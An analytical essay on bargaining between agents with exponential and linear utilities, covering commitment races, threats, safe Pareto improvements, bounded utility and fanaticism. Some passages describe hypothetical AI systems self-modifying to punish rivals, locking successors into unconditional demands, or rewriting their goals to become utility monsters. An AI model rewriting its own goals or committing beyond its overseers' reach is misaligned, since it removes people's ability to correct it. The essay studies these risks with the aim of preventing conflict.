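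One reader objected that the agent should make only rainbows, because they take fewer resources and their location doesn't matter under either hypothesis. The reply was that this is right if the even odds describe what the agent wants. But if they describe its uncertainty about which of two values it already has, making only rainbows risks a complete and avoidable failure. The case for the product depends on the view that each party is owed something, and someone who only wants the highest expected total has no reason to accept that.

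The policy must also maximize some weighted sum. *Geometric UDT* describes this as replacing an honest prior with a fair one. In the paperclip case, the weighted sum is the same for every lottery, so the agent still needs a separate instruction to toss the coin.

### Who counts as a party?

*Geometric UDT* suggests weighting hypotheses by their probability, partly so that the outcome depends less on how we divide them up. If we split one party into two with the same utility function and half the weight each, the outcome doesn't change. But merging parties with different utilities can bring back the original problem.

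If one exponential agent and two linear agents bargain separately with equal weights, each gets a one-in-three chance of the 100 paperclips. If the exponential agent and one linear agent instead bargain as a single party whose utility is the sum of their unscaled utilities, that party gets a two-in-three chance and, if it wins, gives all the paperclips to the exponential agent. The outcome therefore depends on which agents' utilities we add together before taking the product, and the exponential agent gets everything won by the group it is added to.

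Even agents with the same preferences can count as one party or several. Suppose a dispute over 100 paperclips and one over 1,000 are equally likely. If the agents settle each dispute separately, they toss a coin in both cases. If each agent instead bargains as a single party across both possibilities, the exponential agent gives up the smaller prize completely in return for a 55% chance of the larger one.

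The problem is worse when two parties want exactly opposite things. If one party loves paperclips and another hates them just as much, no agreement can benefit both, so at least one factor in the product is always zero or negative. *Geometric UDT* concedes that one such pair can leave the agent indifferent between the default and something that all the other parties would prefer.

Giving an agent a small weight doesn't help if that agent gains nothing, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and multiplying it by 10⁻³⁰ still gives minus infinity. This is awkward for a veil of ignorance that covers every possible agent, since it presumably includes agents with opposite utilities. *Geometric UDT* suggests looking for a policy that is good for a large enough coalition instead of for everyone, but someone then has to choose the coalition.

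### Moving the zero point

The Nash solution doesn't need a common scale, but it does need to know what each party would get without a deal. For a dispute that the two agents settle by drawing lots, let d_E be the exponential agent's fallback as a fraction of the value it places on winning everything, and let d_L be the same for the linear agent. With equal weights, the exponential agent's chance of winning is

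q = (1 + d_E − d_L)/2,

as long as this is between 0 and 1.

In the $100 dispute, where the alternative to a deal is war, the linear player's fallback utility is 0.3 and the exponential agent's is about one in a billion. The Nash solution therefore gives the exponential agent a 35% chance and the linear player 65%.

The linear agent can sometimes improve its position by threatening to make a fight more destructive. Suppose the two agents are bargaining over 100 paperclips, a fight would destroy nothing, and each side is equally likely to win it. The bargain then gives each an even chance of getting all 100. Now suppose the linear agent can commit to destroying five paperclips' worth of the resources if they fight. The expected value of fighting, as a fraction of the value of getting all 100 paperclips, drops from 0.5 to 0.475 for the linear agent and from 0.5 to 0.003 for the exponential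 agent. The bargain now gives the linear agent a 74% chance of getting all 100.

Threats against the linear agent can achieve much more. Suppose the linear agent owns other resources worth 100 units, and the exponential agent can commit to destroying these along with the disputed ones unless the two agents reach a deal. The linear agent's fallback is then −1, and the formula gives the exponential agent everything with certainty.

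The linear agent has no equally powerful reply. If it threatens to destroy all the paperclips that the exponential agent already has, it puts at risk only about e⁻¹⁰⁰ of what that agent hopes to gain. The exponential agent has so little to lose, relative to the prize, that it can risk making almost any threat. So although the Nash solution does not depend on the size of the exponential agent's utilities, their steepness still helps that agent to be hawkish.

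Nash added threats to the theory in 1953. Each player first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and the players then receive the Nash solution calculated from those choices. At the threat point, neither player could get a better deal by changing its threat.

Treutlein gives an example in which two players get 3 each if each plays its best response to the other. If that is the disagreement point, the outcome when bargaining fails, the Nash bargaining solution gives them 4 each. But one player can threaten an action that would leave it with 2 and the other with −3. With the threat as the disagreement point, the player who made it gets 4.75 and the other gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get without bargaining.

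Treutlein doubts that such threats should count. They work only if a player can commit to something it wouldn't want to do when the time came, and a rational opponent should arguably refuse to treat that commitment as the starting point for bargaining. This policy is reasonable, but it requires telling a threat from an ordinary refusal to trade, which depends on what we take the default to be.

Using each player's ordinary self-interested behaviour as the default creates another problem. In one of Treutlein's examples, two of three players could get 5 each by cooperating with each other. The Nash solution for all three gives those two only 4.33 each and gives 5.67 to the third, who has little to offer, so the two would do better to leave the third out. Treutlein suggests instead setting each player's default at the best it could secure if the others, without making threats, chose the efficient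 agreement among themselves that was worst for it. Linear agents with nothing to gain from a paperclip-maximiser might likewise prefer to bargain without it.

Weighting by measure makes threats less effective. The exponential agents' chance becomes

q = d_E + m(1 − d_E − d_L).

If their fallback is negligible and their measure is 10⁻³⁰, the threat that won them everything under equal weights only doubles their chance of getting it, to 2 × 10⁻³⁰. To be certain of getting everything, they would have to threaten losses about 10³⁰ times as large as the prize.

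But the weight applies only to the gains from agreement, and d_E enters the formula in full. Suppose the default is a fight that destroys nothing and that the exponential agent has a 90% chance of winning. Agreement then produces no gain to share, and the agent keeps its 90% chance however rare its kind is.

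## Would agents who did not know who they were commit to hawkish policies?

Each side's payoff without a deal depends partly on what it has committed itself to do. Either agent may therefore improve its position by binding itself to a demand before bargaining starts. The fourth premise puts both agents behind a veil of ignorance. The proposer hoped this would stop them from racing to commit, but the critic thought they might choose hawkish commitments even behind the veil.

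### Commitment races

The usual illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (keep going straight) or swerve. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses the following payoffs, with the first driver's listed first.

| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
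| First driver swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Daring has a higher expected utility than swerving if the chance that the other driver dares is below one in six. If the first driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the second gets 1 by swerving and −9 by daring, and so swerves. If both throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, they crash.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who choose actions purely by their expected consequences can get caught in contests like this. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried enough about their reputation. Whoever commits first can therefore largely control what the other does. Because an agent adapts to the commitments it has learned about, committing "first" here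 means committing while knowing little about the other side, rather than acting earlier in time. Each agent gains by committing early, even though the agents as a group would do better to learn more before committing.

A commitment can also look fair to the agent that makes it. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution gives, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and end up at war. The two solutions can give very different outcomes, as they did when one exponential agent faced 999,999 linear agents with a common goal. Kokotajlo thought commitment races might be a big problem.

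Exponential agents have an advantage in a race to commit because they are less willing to back down. Suppose a linear agent moves first, committing to keep 99 of 100 paperclips and to destroy them all if the other side refuses. Another linear agent would accept the one remaining paperclip unless it thought there was more than a 1% chance that the threat was a bluff and refusing would win it all 100. An exponential agent would refuse if it put that chance above about 6 in 10⁴⁴.

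The veil works well for ordinary Chicken. Someone with an equal chance of being either driver expects 3 from every outcome except the crash, which is worth −9. They would rule out racing and wouldn't mind which driver swerved. But the two drivers have the same payoffs with the roles reversed, so nobody has to decide whose gains count for more.

### The exponential agent behind the veil

Now suppose the chooser has a chance m of being an exponential agent and a chance 1 − m of being a linear one, and the two agents have to divide resources for 100 paperclips. They could split them evenly. Under a hawkish policy, the exponential agent demands everything and the linear agent gives way. If we naively treat their units of utility as equal, the hawkish policy has the higher expected utility when

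m(e¹⁰⁰ − e⁵⁰) > 50(1 − m).

This is true whenever m is above about 2 × 10⁻⁴². With a measure of 10⁻³⁰, the result isn't close.

| Policy | Exponential agent's expected utility | Linear agent's expected utility | Expected utility behind the veil if m = 10⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 50 | 50 |
| Coin toss for everything | 1.3 × 10⁴³ | 50 | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| Exponential agent gets everything | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 0 | 2.7 × 10¹³ |

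A coin toss is a better alternative than the even split, because it is just as good for the linear agent and far better for the exponential one. Comparing the hawkish policy with the coin toss raises the threshold for m only to about 4 × 10⁻⁴². The total changes at a constant rate with the exponential agent's chance of winning, so giving that agent either no chance or a certain win is always at least as good as the coin toss.

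The calculation also overstates the linear agents' losses, because it counts all of them as losing 50 units. If exponential agents are rare and each has a dispute with only one linear agent, most linear agents lose nothing. The losers then have the same total measure as the winners, so m cancels out and the hawkish policy is better however small m is.

So far the linear agent has given in without resisting. If it might resist, and resistance would leave both agents with nothing, the exponential agent still prefers demanding everything to taking a guaranteed 50 paperclips, as long as the demand succeeds in at least about 2 in 10²² cases. Someone behind the veil is more careful, because they will probably turn out to be the linear agent. With m at 10⁻³⁰, they would want the demand to succeed in at least 2 cases in a trillion, so they would still accept almost certain ruin.

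Both figures assume that the alternative is an even split. If the agents can rely on a coin toss for everything, neither the exponential agent nor the chooser would favour the demand unless it succeeded more than half the time. This option makes them much less willing to risk ruin, but the chooser still wants the linear agent to hand over its paperclips peacefully.

All this depends on treating the units as equal. If c of the exponential agent's units equal one of the linear agent's, the condition for preferring the hawkish policy to an even split becomes roughly

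m/(1 − m) > 50c/e¹⁰⁰.

m has to be more than a third if we give both agents' utilities the same range, and more than about 11% if we give them the same variance, with all splits equally likely. Hiding the chooser's values behind a veil doesn't determine which of these scales to use.

For very small m, the choice depends only on the ratio of m to c. Halving the measure of exponential agents has the same effect as doubling the number of their units that equal one of the linear agent's. Two agents behind the veil could therefore disagree about how common exponential agents are, or about how much those agents' gains count, and either disagreement would affect the choice in the same way. A comment on *Geometric UDT* similarly suggests that an updateless agent's probabilities look more like a measure of how much it cares about each possibility.

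### If everyone uses the same veil

Suppose that all the agents accept the same prior and the same units, and follow the policy they would have chosen behind the veil. The linear agent then concedes without a fight, as the proposer pointed out. The exponential agent doesn't need to make a threat, so "hawkish" is a slightly misleading word for what it does. The veil ends commitment races in this case, but the linear agent loses everything it had at stake.

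The linear agents also need to know whom they are dealing with. If they give everything to anyone with steep enough preferences, other agents have a reason to fake such preferences or to rewrite their own goals. A commenter on *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), discusses agents that turn themselves into utility monsters, or into "rocks" that can only repeat an ultimatum. Others can refuse to deal with such agents, to discourage anyone from making that change. If agents can hide how they came to have their preferences, people will start to suspect every rock they meet. By the same reasoning, an agent that had always been exponential might be refused along with the impostors.

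### If they don't

The race starts again if agents favour different priors or units. In the critic's example of five equally natural priors, one agent did slightly better under one of them. When utilities are exponential, the differences can be much larger. With equal units, maximising the sum gives all 100 paperclips to the exponential agent if m is above about 4 × 10⁻⁴², and to the linear agent otherwise. Suppose the five priors set m at 10⁻⁴⁴, 10⁻⁴³, 10⁻⁴², 10⁻⁴¹ and 10⁻⁴⁰. It is hard to imagine evidence that would distinguish these numbers, but the linear agent gets everything under the first three and nothing under the other two.

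This can be harder to settle than Chicken. A driver who swerves still gets 1, which is much better than crashing. But an agent that would get nothing under its opponent's prior loses nothing by fighting, unless the fight also risks something else it values. So each side can have a reason to commit early to its own prior and no reason to yield to the other's.

The proposer answered that agents would choose the prior that best promotes cooperation. But any of the five priors would prevent conflict if everyone adopted it. To choose among them, the agents need one to stand out, perhaps because it is simpler, and must expect each other to notice this.

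The critic accepted that agents with odd priors are somewhat less likely than agents with ordinary ones. That helps if a hawk needs reasonably good odds before it will hold out, but an exponential agent that gets nothing under the common prior may hold out at any odds. The measure-weighted Nash solution would give it a small chance of getting everything, such as 10⁻³⁰, so it would still gain by holding out if it thought that doing so gave it a better chance of getting its way.

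### Would capable agents avoid the race?

Being updateless protects an agent from some kinds of manipulation. Suppose a driver dares only after seeing that the other driver will swerve. This driver never crashes, but an opponent who foresees the policy will always dare and win. A driver who ignores what the opponent does can't be manipulated in this way, but may crash.

There seems to be no general way to avoid this trade-off. An agent can't learn everything and then decide which information to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. Even thinking about what a sensible opponent would do could weaken its position, so it might commit before thinking much.

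Two updateless drivers who ignore each other's choices again play Chicken based on their priors. With the payoffs in the table, they crash if each initially put the chance of the other daring below one in six. They may both regret the result, even though each made a bet that looked good beforehand. More intelligence doesn't necessarily prevent this, because capable agents can share a decision theory and still have different priors or different ways of approximating ideal reasoning. One agent's decision to be fair may therefore be weak evidence of what the other will do.

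In an April 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Neither can check what the other has done until afterwards. Each could instead promise to back down if the demands turned out to be incompatible. But that would give its opponent a reason to demand more, so both may prefer an unconditional commitment.

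The 2025 post on commitment races was more optimistic. It argued that agents are under little time pressure, because they can think for as long as they like before committing, provided that they don't look at the other side's commitment first and don't become too complicated for the other side to read. Simple agents that can't negotiate win in thought experiments, but according to the post, such agents in real life either have little power or were created by more intelligent agents, in which case the deal is with their creators.

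In the post's main example, two sides divide a pie, and each commits to demanding 51% without looking at the other's demand. Each side destroys anything above 49% that the other takes, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share ends up below 51%. Both end up with 47%, so slightly incompatible demands destroy little of the pie. But if both demand d%, the same rule leaves each with (200 − 3d)%, so demands of 60% leave each side with 20%, and demands of two thirds leave nothing.

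The post expects superintelligent agents to predict each other well enough that their demands nearly match. An exponential agent is a problem for this scheme. Suppose it demands 99 of 100 paperclips from a linear agent that demands 50. Under the punishment rule, the linear agent gets nothing and the exponential agent gets 25. The exponential agent would have preferred an even split. But if more than about 5 in 10²² of its opponents would give way, demanding 99 was still the better bet.

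Four days after publishing, the post's author reported a possibly fatal flaw in the argument. It may make sense to yield to an opponent that committed to an ultimatum without knowing that you would yield in such cases. Yielding avoids a fight, and a policy the opponent didn't know about can't have encouraged its commitment. But if agents reason this way, an ignorant agent can win by committing first, and the race to commit may return.

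Agents can also respond to unfair demands in a way that makes them unprofitable. Suppose two people have $10 to divide, and one proposes to keep $6 and give the other $4. If the other thinks $5 each would be fair, they can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to offer an even split. In the Chicken example, tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth 3 to each driver. If one driver thinks this is fair and the other throws out their steering wheel, the first can swerve with a probability slightly below 6/7. This avoids most crashes while giving the other driver no reason to throw out the wheel.

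This response deters only opponents who foresee it and adjust. How well it works on an exponential agent depends on what the linear agent offers instead. If the offer is an even split, the linear agent has to reject a demand for everything in all but about 2 in 10²² cases. Even that may fail, because the exponential agent may think its chance of meeting someone who always gives way is higher than 2 in 10²². If the offer is a reliable coin toss for everything, the linear agent only has to reject the demand slightly more than half the time. The demand is then worthwhile only if the exponential agent expects most of its opponents to give way.

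### Safe Pareto improvements

The approaches above work best when agents have similar ideas about what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require this. It is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two main examples.

In a simulated conflict, the agents make the same demands as before, but if the talks fail, they accept the result of a simulated war. In the $100 dispute, this would save each side the $20 cost of fighting. Powell's peaceful lottery works in much the same way, but the agents use the simulated war only if they fail to reach a deal.

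The other example is a surrogate goal. Suppose an exponential agent threatens to destroy a linear agent's other resources. The linear agent could hand the negotiations to a successor that cares slightly more about something harmless, such as a worthless token, than about those resources. The exponential agent then does better by threatening the token. If the talks fail and the exponential agent carries out its threat, the linear agent keeps its resources.

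Sauerberg and Oesterheld show how something similar could work in Chicken. If each driver expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects a payoff of 5 and will turn down a coin toss worth 3. Suppose the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would normally never concede, because swerving always gives them a higher payoff. But the drivers can commit to using this option as follows.

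Each driver secretly writes down "dare" or "swerve", and they have agreed in advance what to do for each pair of answers. If the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays them 3, which leaves the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", they crash with a probability of 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, so each gets −2 on average. Every payoff is half the original plus 2.5. As in the original game, daring is worthwhile only if the chance that the other driver dares is below one in six, so each driver should write down whatever they would have done in that game. Neither does worse than they would have in the original game, whichever of them was right about how it would have gone.

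The payment in this example requires a common currency. Paperclips wouldn't work well, because an exponential agent and a linear agent value the same paperclip very differently depending on how many they already have. They could pay each other in chances of winning the whole prize, since both value such a chance in proportion to its probability.

Each agent also needs a reason to adopt an improvement like this. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents that act through computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default demand. If the defaults clash and both programs allow renegotiation, each outputs a set of outcomes that it would accept as improvements. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome in both.

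For example, suppose two people's AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. Each person gets a utility of 3 from their favourite slot, 1 from the other's favourite and 1 from a third slot. If each assistant insists on its own person's favourite, there is no meeting and both people get 0. If the assistants can renegotiate, they can fall back on the third slot, which gives each person 1, the same as if their own assistant had conceded.

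DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the agents' beliefs, each agent is willing to renegotiate at least this far. Each then gets at least the worst payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, where an outcome is efficient if no agent can do better without another doing worse. They also show that agents can't always expect a better guarantee.

This guarantee is weak when the two agents divide 100 paperclips, because giving all of them to the exponential agent is efficient, so the linear agent could still get none. The guarantee is more useful if the exponential agent has also threatened to destroy the linear agent's other resources, because the linear agent would keep those.

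The main assumption is, roughly, that opponents won't punish an agent for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that agents might bargain harder if they know failure will do less damage, much as insured people may take more risks. To prevent this, each agent could require the other to make the same demands as if the first had refused to renegotiate.

Even that might not be enough. An agent might demand 60% whether or not its opponent takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the opponent would refuse. Researchers haven't settled whether this should count as bargaining harder. It may also be hard to verify what an agent would have demanded in circumstances that never arose.

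An exponential agent would be strongly tempted to raise its demands. In the $100 dispute, it would accept a very small chance of winning to avoid a real war. But a simulated war at even odds would do it no harm, so it has no reason to accept less than an even chance. If it kept its demands unchanged, it would still get only the much smaller chance it would have accepted for fear of a real war.

Agents might also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem in another form. The theorem partly solves this, but only under its assumptions about the agents' beliefs. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced AIs would probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that earlier AIs, or the people overseeing them, might make hasty commitments that rule this out.

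Safe Pareto improvements, such as simulated conflict and surrogate goals, are designed to preserve each side's bargaining power. A linear agent that would have given in to a demand for everything without them still gives in with them, and the exponential agent still gets all the paperclips.

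## Can bounded utilities or ignoring small probabilities stop the argument?

Simulated conflicts and surrogate goals do not change the exponential agent's demands. Two other proposals change how much weight the decision-maker gives those demands, either by limiting how good or bad an outcome can be or by ignoring outcomes that are too improbable.

People can adopt either rule for their own choices, but they can't impose it on another agent's preferences. Suppose a mediator has to divide resources for a million paperclips between an exponential agent and a linear one. The mediator maximises the sum of their unscaled utilities, but never counts more than 10³⁰ units for either. The exponential agent reaches this cap at about 69 paperclips, so the mediator gives it 69 and the linear agent the rest. But the exponential agent's own utility has no cap, and 69 paperclips are almost worthless to it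 compared with a million. It would still rather fight at nearly any odds, so the mediator needs some way to enforce the division.

A cap removes the steep end of the exponential agent's curve, whereas rescaling both agents' utilities to the same range keeps it and so leads to all-or-nothing results. Someone behind the veil of ignorance who used the same cap would never sacrifice the linear agent's resources to give the exponential agent more than 69 paperclips.

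The mediator could instead add up the agents' full utilities and then apply a bounded function to the total. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) studies a view of this kind, on which a larger total is always better but each further increase eventually matters less. Bounding the total can change choices between gambles, but not which of two certain outcomes is better. The total is highest when the exponential agent gets everything, so if that agent certainly exists and would certainly win, the mediator would still give it everything.

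### The case for a limit

One formal argument for bounded utility comes from the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to derive expected utility. If you prefer a first gamble to a second, and the second to a third, the continuity axiom requires that some mixture of the first and third be worse than the second. Suppose a ticket pays one paperclip for every toss of a coin, up to and including the first heads. The chance of winning n paperclips halves with each extra one, so the ticket has infinite expected utility for an exponential agent. This agent therefore prefers any chance of the ticket, even one in a googol, with nothing otherwise, to a million certain paperclips. As Kosonen explains, every unbounded utility function allows some gamble like this, so the axiom rules out all unbounded utility functions, provided that gambles can have infinitely many outcomes.

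De Blanc's theorem, that expected utilities diverge under the usual complexity priors unless utility is bounded, also supports a limit. Another argument uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that someone would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. The philosopher Vann McGee constructed one for agents with unbounded utility in *An airtight Dutch book* (1999). In the following version, a bookmaker tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the amounts are in units of utility.

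| Bet | Heads first on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 0 | −4 | +9 | 0 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −10 | +21 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −22 | 1/32 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | |

The fourth bet wins 45 if heads first comes up on toss 5, and the series continues in the same way. Each bet's win is one more than twice its loss, which makes the bet favourable. But each loss is one more than the win on the bet before, so an agent that takes the whole series loses 1 unit no matter which toss is the first to land heads.

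Yudkowsky's *Trust in Bayes* points out that the argument doesn't require utility to be linear in anything, or any outcome to have infinite utility. An exponential agent could play with a stake of one paperclip, because each loss after the first comes out of the previous win. The bookmaker would need only about 0.7 more paperclips in stock for each further bet.

The obvious reply is that nobody can take infinitely many bets. An agent that stops after ten bets loses 1 unit with probability 1,023/1,024 and wins 3,069 units with probability 1/2,048. Its expected gain is just under half a unit, so it has made no mistake by its own standards. McGee accepted that the example had little practical interest. In a passage that *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* quotes, he replied that it would be surprising if rationality depended on having only finitely many choices to make.

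A reader of that post compared the puzzle to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which goes to plus or minus infinity depending on how we pair the terms, though nobody concludes that there must be a largest whole number. In McGee's series, the expected gains of the separate bets add up to half a unit, while the expected value of all the bets together is −1. A comment on *Trust in Bayes* notes that the two figures always agree if utilities are bounded, so judging each bet by its expected value can't go wrong in this way.

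A high limit doesn't help much in practice, though. If no prize can be worth more than a million units to the agent, the bookmaker runs out of large enough prizes after 18 bets. But the agent takes all 18 and loses 1 unit with probability 262,143/262,144.

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* finds introspection more persuasive than any of the mathematics. When its author tries to imagine an ideal world, further improvements seem to bring it closer to an optimum rather than each adding the same amount of value. The post concedes that someone who valued only the number of paperclips would not have this experience, because adding more paperclips would always improve the world. Introspection can therefore give a person a reason to adopt a limit on utility, but it doesn't give the exponential agent a reason to do so.

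### What a limit costs

For someone who adds up welfare, a limit on utility means that extra happy lives matter less when many already exist. Kosonen describes some awkward results. Saving a very large number of lives for certain can be better than a 99.9% chance of saving any larger number. If a coin toss would create many more happy lives on heads and give one more person a headache on tails, the risk of the headache can make the toss a bad idea.

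Kosonen also proves that a bounded function of total welfare conflicts with Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that one prospect is better overall than another if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Suppose the social value of a total welfare of W is 1 − e^(−0.01W), the same shape as the bounded AI's utility. A coin toss will determine whether 100 strangers have good lives, worth 1,000 units in total, or neutral lives, worth 0. We can't affect that, but we can choose between two prospects for Alice.

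| | Heads | Tails | Expected social value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | Alice 30, strangers 1,000 | Alice 0, strangers 0 | 0.500 |
| Safe | Alice 10, strangers 1,000 | Alice 10, strangers 0 | 0.548 |

Risky gives Alice 15 units on average and Safe gives her 10. Risky is better for her even if her own attitude to risk follows the same bounded curve. The two prospects are equally good for the strangers. Yet the rule picks Safe, which has the higher social value because Alice's extra welfare on heads comes when the total is already near its limit.

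Changing Alice's attitude to risk wouldn't remove the conflict. Suppose a coin toss would either add 10 units to Alice's welfare or remove 10, and the social ranking never counted this gamble as worse than leaving her alone, however well off everyone else was. Then raising total welfare from 10 to 20 would have to add at least as much social value as raising it from 0 to 10, and so on for every later step, so social value would have no upper limit. If the ranking never counted the gamble as better than leaving her alone, similar reasoning shows that social value would have no lower limit. A ranking with both limits must therefore oppose the gamble at some levels of other people's welfare and favour it at others. But whether the gamble is good for Alice doesn't depend on other people's welfare, so the ranking must sometimes go against her interests when nobody else has anything at stake.

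Capping each agent's utility separately leads to the same kind of conflict. Even if nobody else wanted paperclips, the mediator with the cap of 10³⁰ units would refuse to swap the exponential agent's 69 certain paperclips for an even chance of a million, and the agent would find this refusal absurd.

A further objection to bounded utilities is that they would make our choices depend on how much value exists in distant places or times. Suppose the social value of a total W is W/(100 + W) when W is positive, and we can either create 50 units of welfare for certain or take an even chance of creating 150. If there is no other welfare in the world, the certain 50 is better, with a value of 0.333 against 0.300. If the ancient Egyptians enjoyed 1,000 units, the gamble is better, with 0.9145 against 0.9130, so we would need to know about their welfare before deciding whom to help today.

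The function 1 − e^(−0.01W) partly avoids this objection. Welfare elsewhere multiplies the difference between any two of our options by the same factor, so it can't reverse their order unless that welfare is correlated with what we choose, as in Alice's case. But this function has no lower limit. A total of −1,000 units has a social value of about −22,000, while no total has a value above 1. Capping each agent's contribution also avoids the Egyptology objection, because distant agents add the same amount whatever we do. But the total can still grow without limit as the number of agents grows, so a mugger can still succeed by threatening enough people.

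### Ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring very small probabilities in the early eighteenth century, in response to a puzzle he had invented. In the St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads. The player gets $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected winnings, so they are infinite. But Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play.

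The simplest way to ignore small probabilities is to set a threshold, assume that any outcome less probable than this won't happen, and maximise expected utility over the rest. The naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which sensible people ignore. Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768. More recently, Bradley Monton has suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion. If we describe outcomes in enough detail, they all fall below any threshold, so we have to group them, perhaps by counting outcomes with the same utility as one.

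An agent with unbounded utilities that ignores probabilities below some threshold will still give up any certain good for a large enough prize at odds slightly better than the threshold. If the exponential agent adopted Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, it would accept practically any share when its chance of winning a fight was below the threshold, but would concede no more than about 35 paperclips when its chance was just above it. Nobody else can make the agent adopt a threshold, either.

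Discounters are also vulnerable to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave someone paying for what they could have had for free. Suppose a discounter ignores chances below one in a million, and a light has a one-in-1,000 chance of coming on. Ticket B pays 1 unit if it does. Ticket A pays a billion units if the light comes on and a second draw, with odds of one in 10,000, also succeeds. A's overall chance is one in 10 million, so the discounter considers it worthless and prefers B. But if the light comes on, A's chance rises to one in 10,000, which is above the threshold, and the discounter will swap B for A. The discounter foresees this and pays a small fee now to rule out the swap, although they could keep B for free by refusing to swap. Kosonen makes a similar objection to people who ignore whatever they know won't happen, since they can lose that knowledge when they get new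 evidence.

An updateless discounter wouldn't pay the fee, because it would stick to its original plan and keep B. But after the light came on, it would keep a single unit rather than take a one-in-10,000 chance of a billion units.

Small probabilities can also add up across people. Suppose someone fires a gun into the air to entertain a crowd of 100,000, and each person has a one-in-100,000 chance of being hit. If we ignore risks below Buffon's threshold, the shot is good for each person, who gets a moment's excitement. But because the bullet can hit only one person, the chance that it hits somebody is the sum of the individual risks, which is 1. Kosonen's other example is an asteroid that many separate defence systems could try to stop. If each operator ignores their own tiny chance of success, nobody tries, even though together they would almost certainly succeed.

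Discounting small probabilities also gives no reason to ignore agents that are rare but certain to exist, because it applies only to improbable outcomes. The measure of these agents is their share of the population, not the probability that they exist.

Behind the veil of ignorance, that share does become a probability. A discounter there would ignore a 10⁻³⁰ chance of being exponential, so the case for hawkish policies would fail. But they would also have to ignore the chance of being in any other small group, which, with Monton's threshold and a population of 10⁴⁰, means any group with fewer than about 5 × 10²⁴ members. They would accept any harm to such a group in exchange for a slight benefit to everyone else.

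### Arguments for fanaticism

Bounding utilities and ignoring small probabilities both avoid fanaticism, the view that any certain good, however great, is worse than some tiny probability of a large enough good. But Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every alternative to fanaticism has serious drawbacks. A theory that isn't fanatical, or "reckless" in their terms, must either be timid, refusing an arbitrarily large potential gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or give up transitivity, so that one option can beat a second, and the second a third, without the first beating the third.

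In their example, you have one year to live, and the devil offers you a 99.9% chance of ten happy years instead. He then keeps offering ten times as many years, each time in return for multiplying your chance by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10^50,000 years. An agent whose utility from t years is 1 − e^(−0.01t) accepts the first three offers and refuses the fourth, preferring a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years to a 99.6% chance of 10,000. An agent following any timid theory has to refuse at some point, and the refusal always looks overcautious.

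A second argument uses separability, the principle that what happens in distant places we can't affect is irrelevant to our choices. Suppose we can have either a 50% chance of creating 1,000 happy lives or a 1% chance of creating 10, and the two options would succeed in different cases. The first is clearly better. Now suppose that 10 happy lives will exist on a distant planet in exactly the cases where the first option would succeed. Counting both places, the first option gives a 50% chance of 1,010 lives, and the second gives a 51% chance of 10. By separability, the first must still be better, so we have accepted a slightly lower probability in return for a larger payoff, as in the devil's trades. Repeating this step and applying transitivity leads to fanaticism.

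Hayden Wilkinson and Jeffrey Russell developed a third argument, which uses a principle that is even harder to reject than the comparison between 50% and 1%. The principle is that one prospect is better than another if it stochastically dominates it, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* explains the argument with a choice between Safe, which creates one happy life, and Risky, which has a small chance of creating many.

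To keep the numbers simple, suppose Risky has a 20% chance of creating nine lives. Suppose also that a distant planet will have no happy lives in the cases where Risky succeeds, and is otherwise equally likely to have any number from one to eight.

| Total happy lives | Chance if we choose Safe | Chance if we choose Risky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| Each number from 2 to 8 | 10% | 10% |
| 9 | 10% | 20% |

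Once we include the planet, the only difference is that Risky moves a 10% chance from one life to nine, so Risky is better. By separability, it must also be better without the planet. The construction works for any probability. If Risky had a one-in-a-million chance of success, a prize of slightly more than a million lives would be enough.

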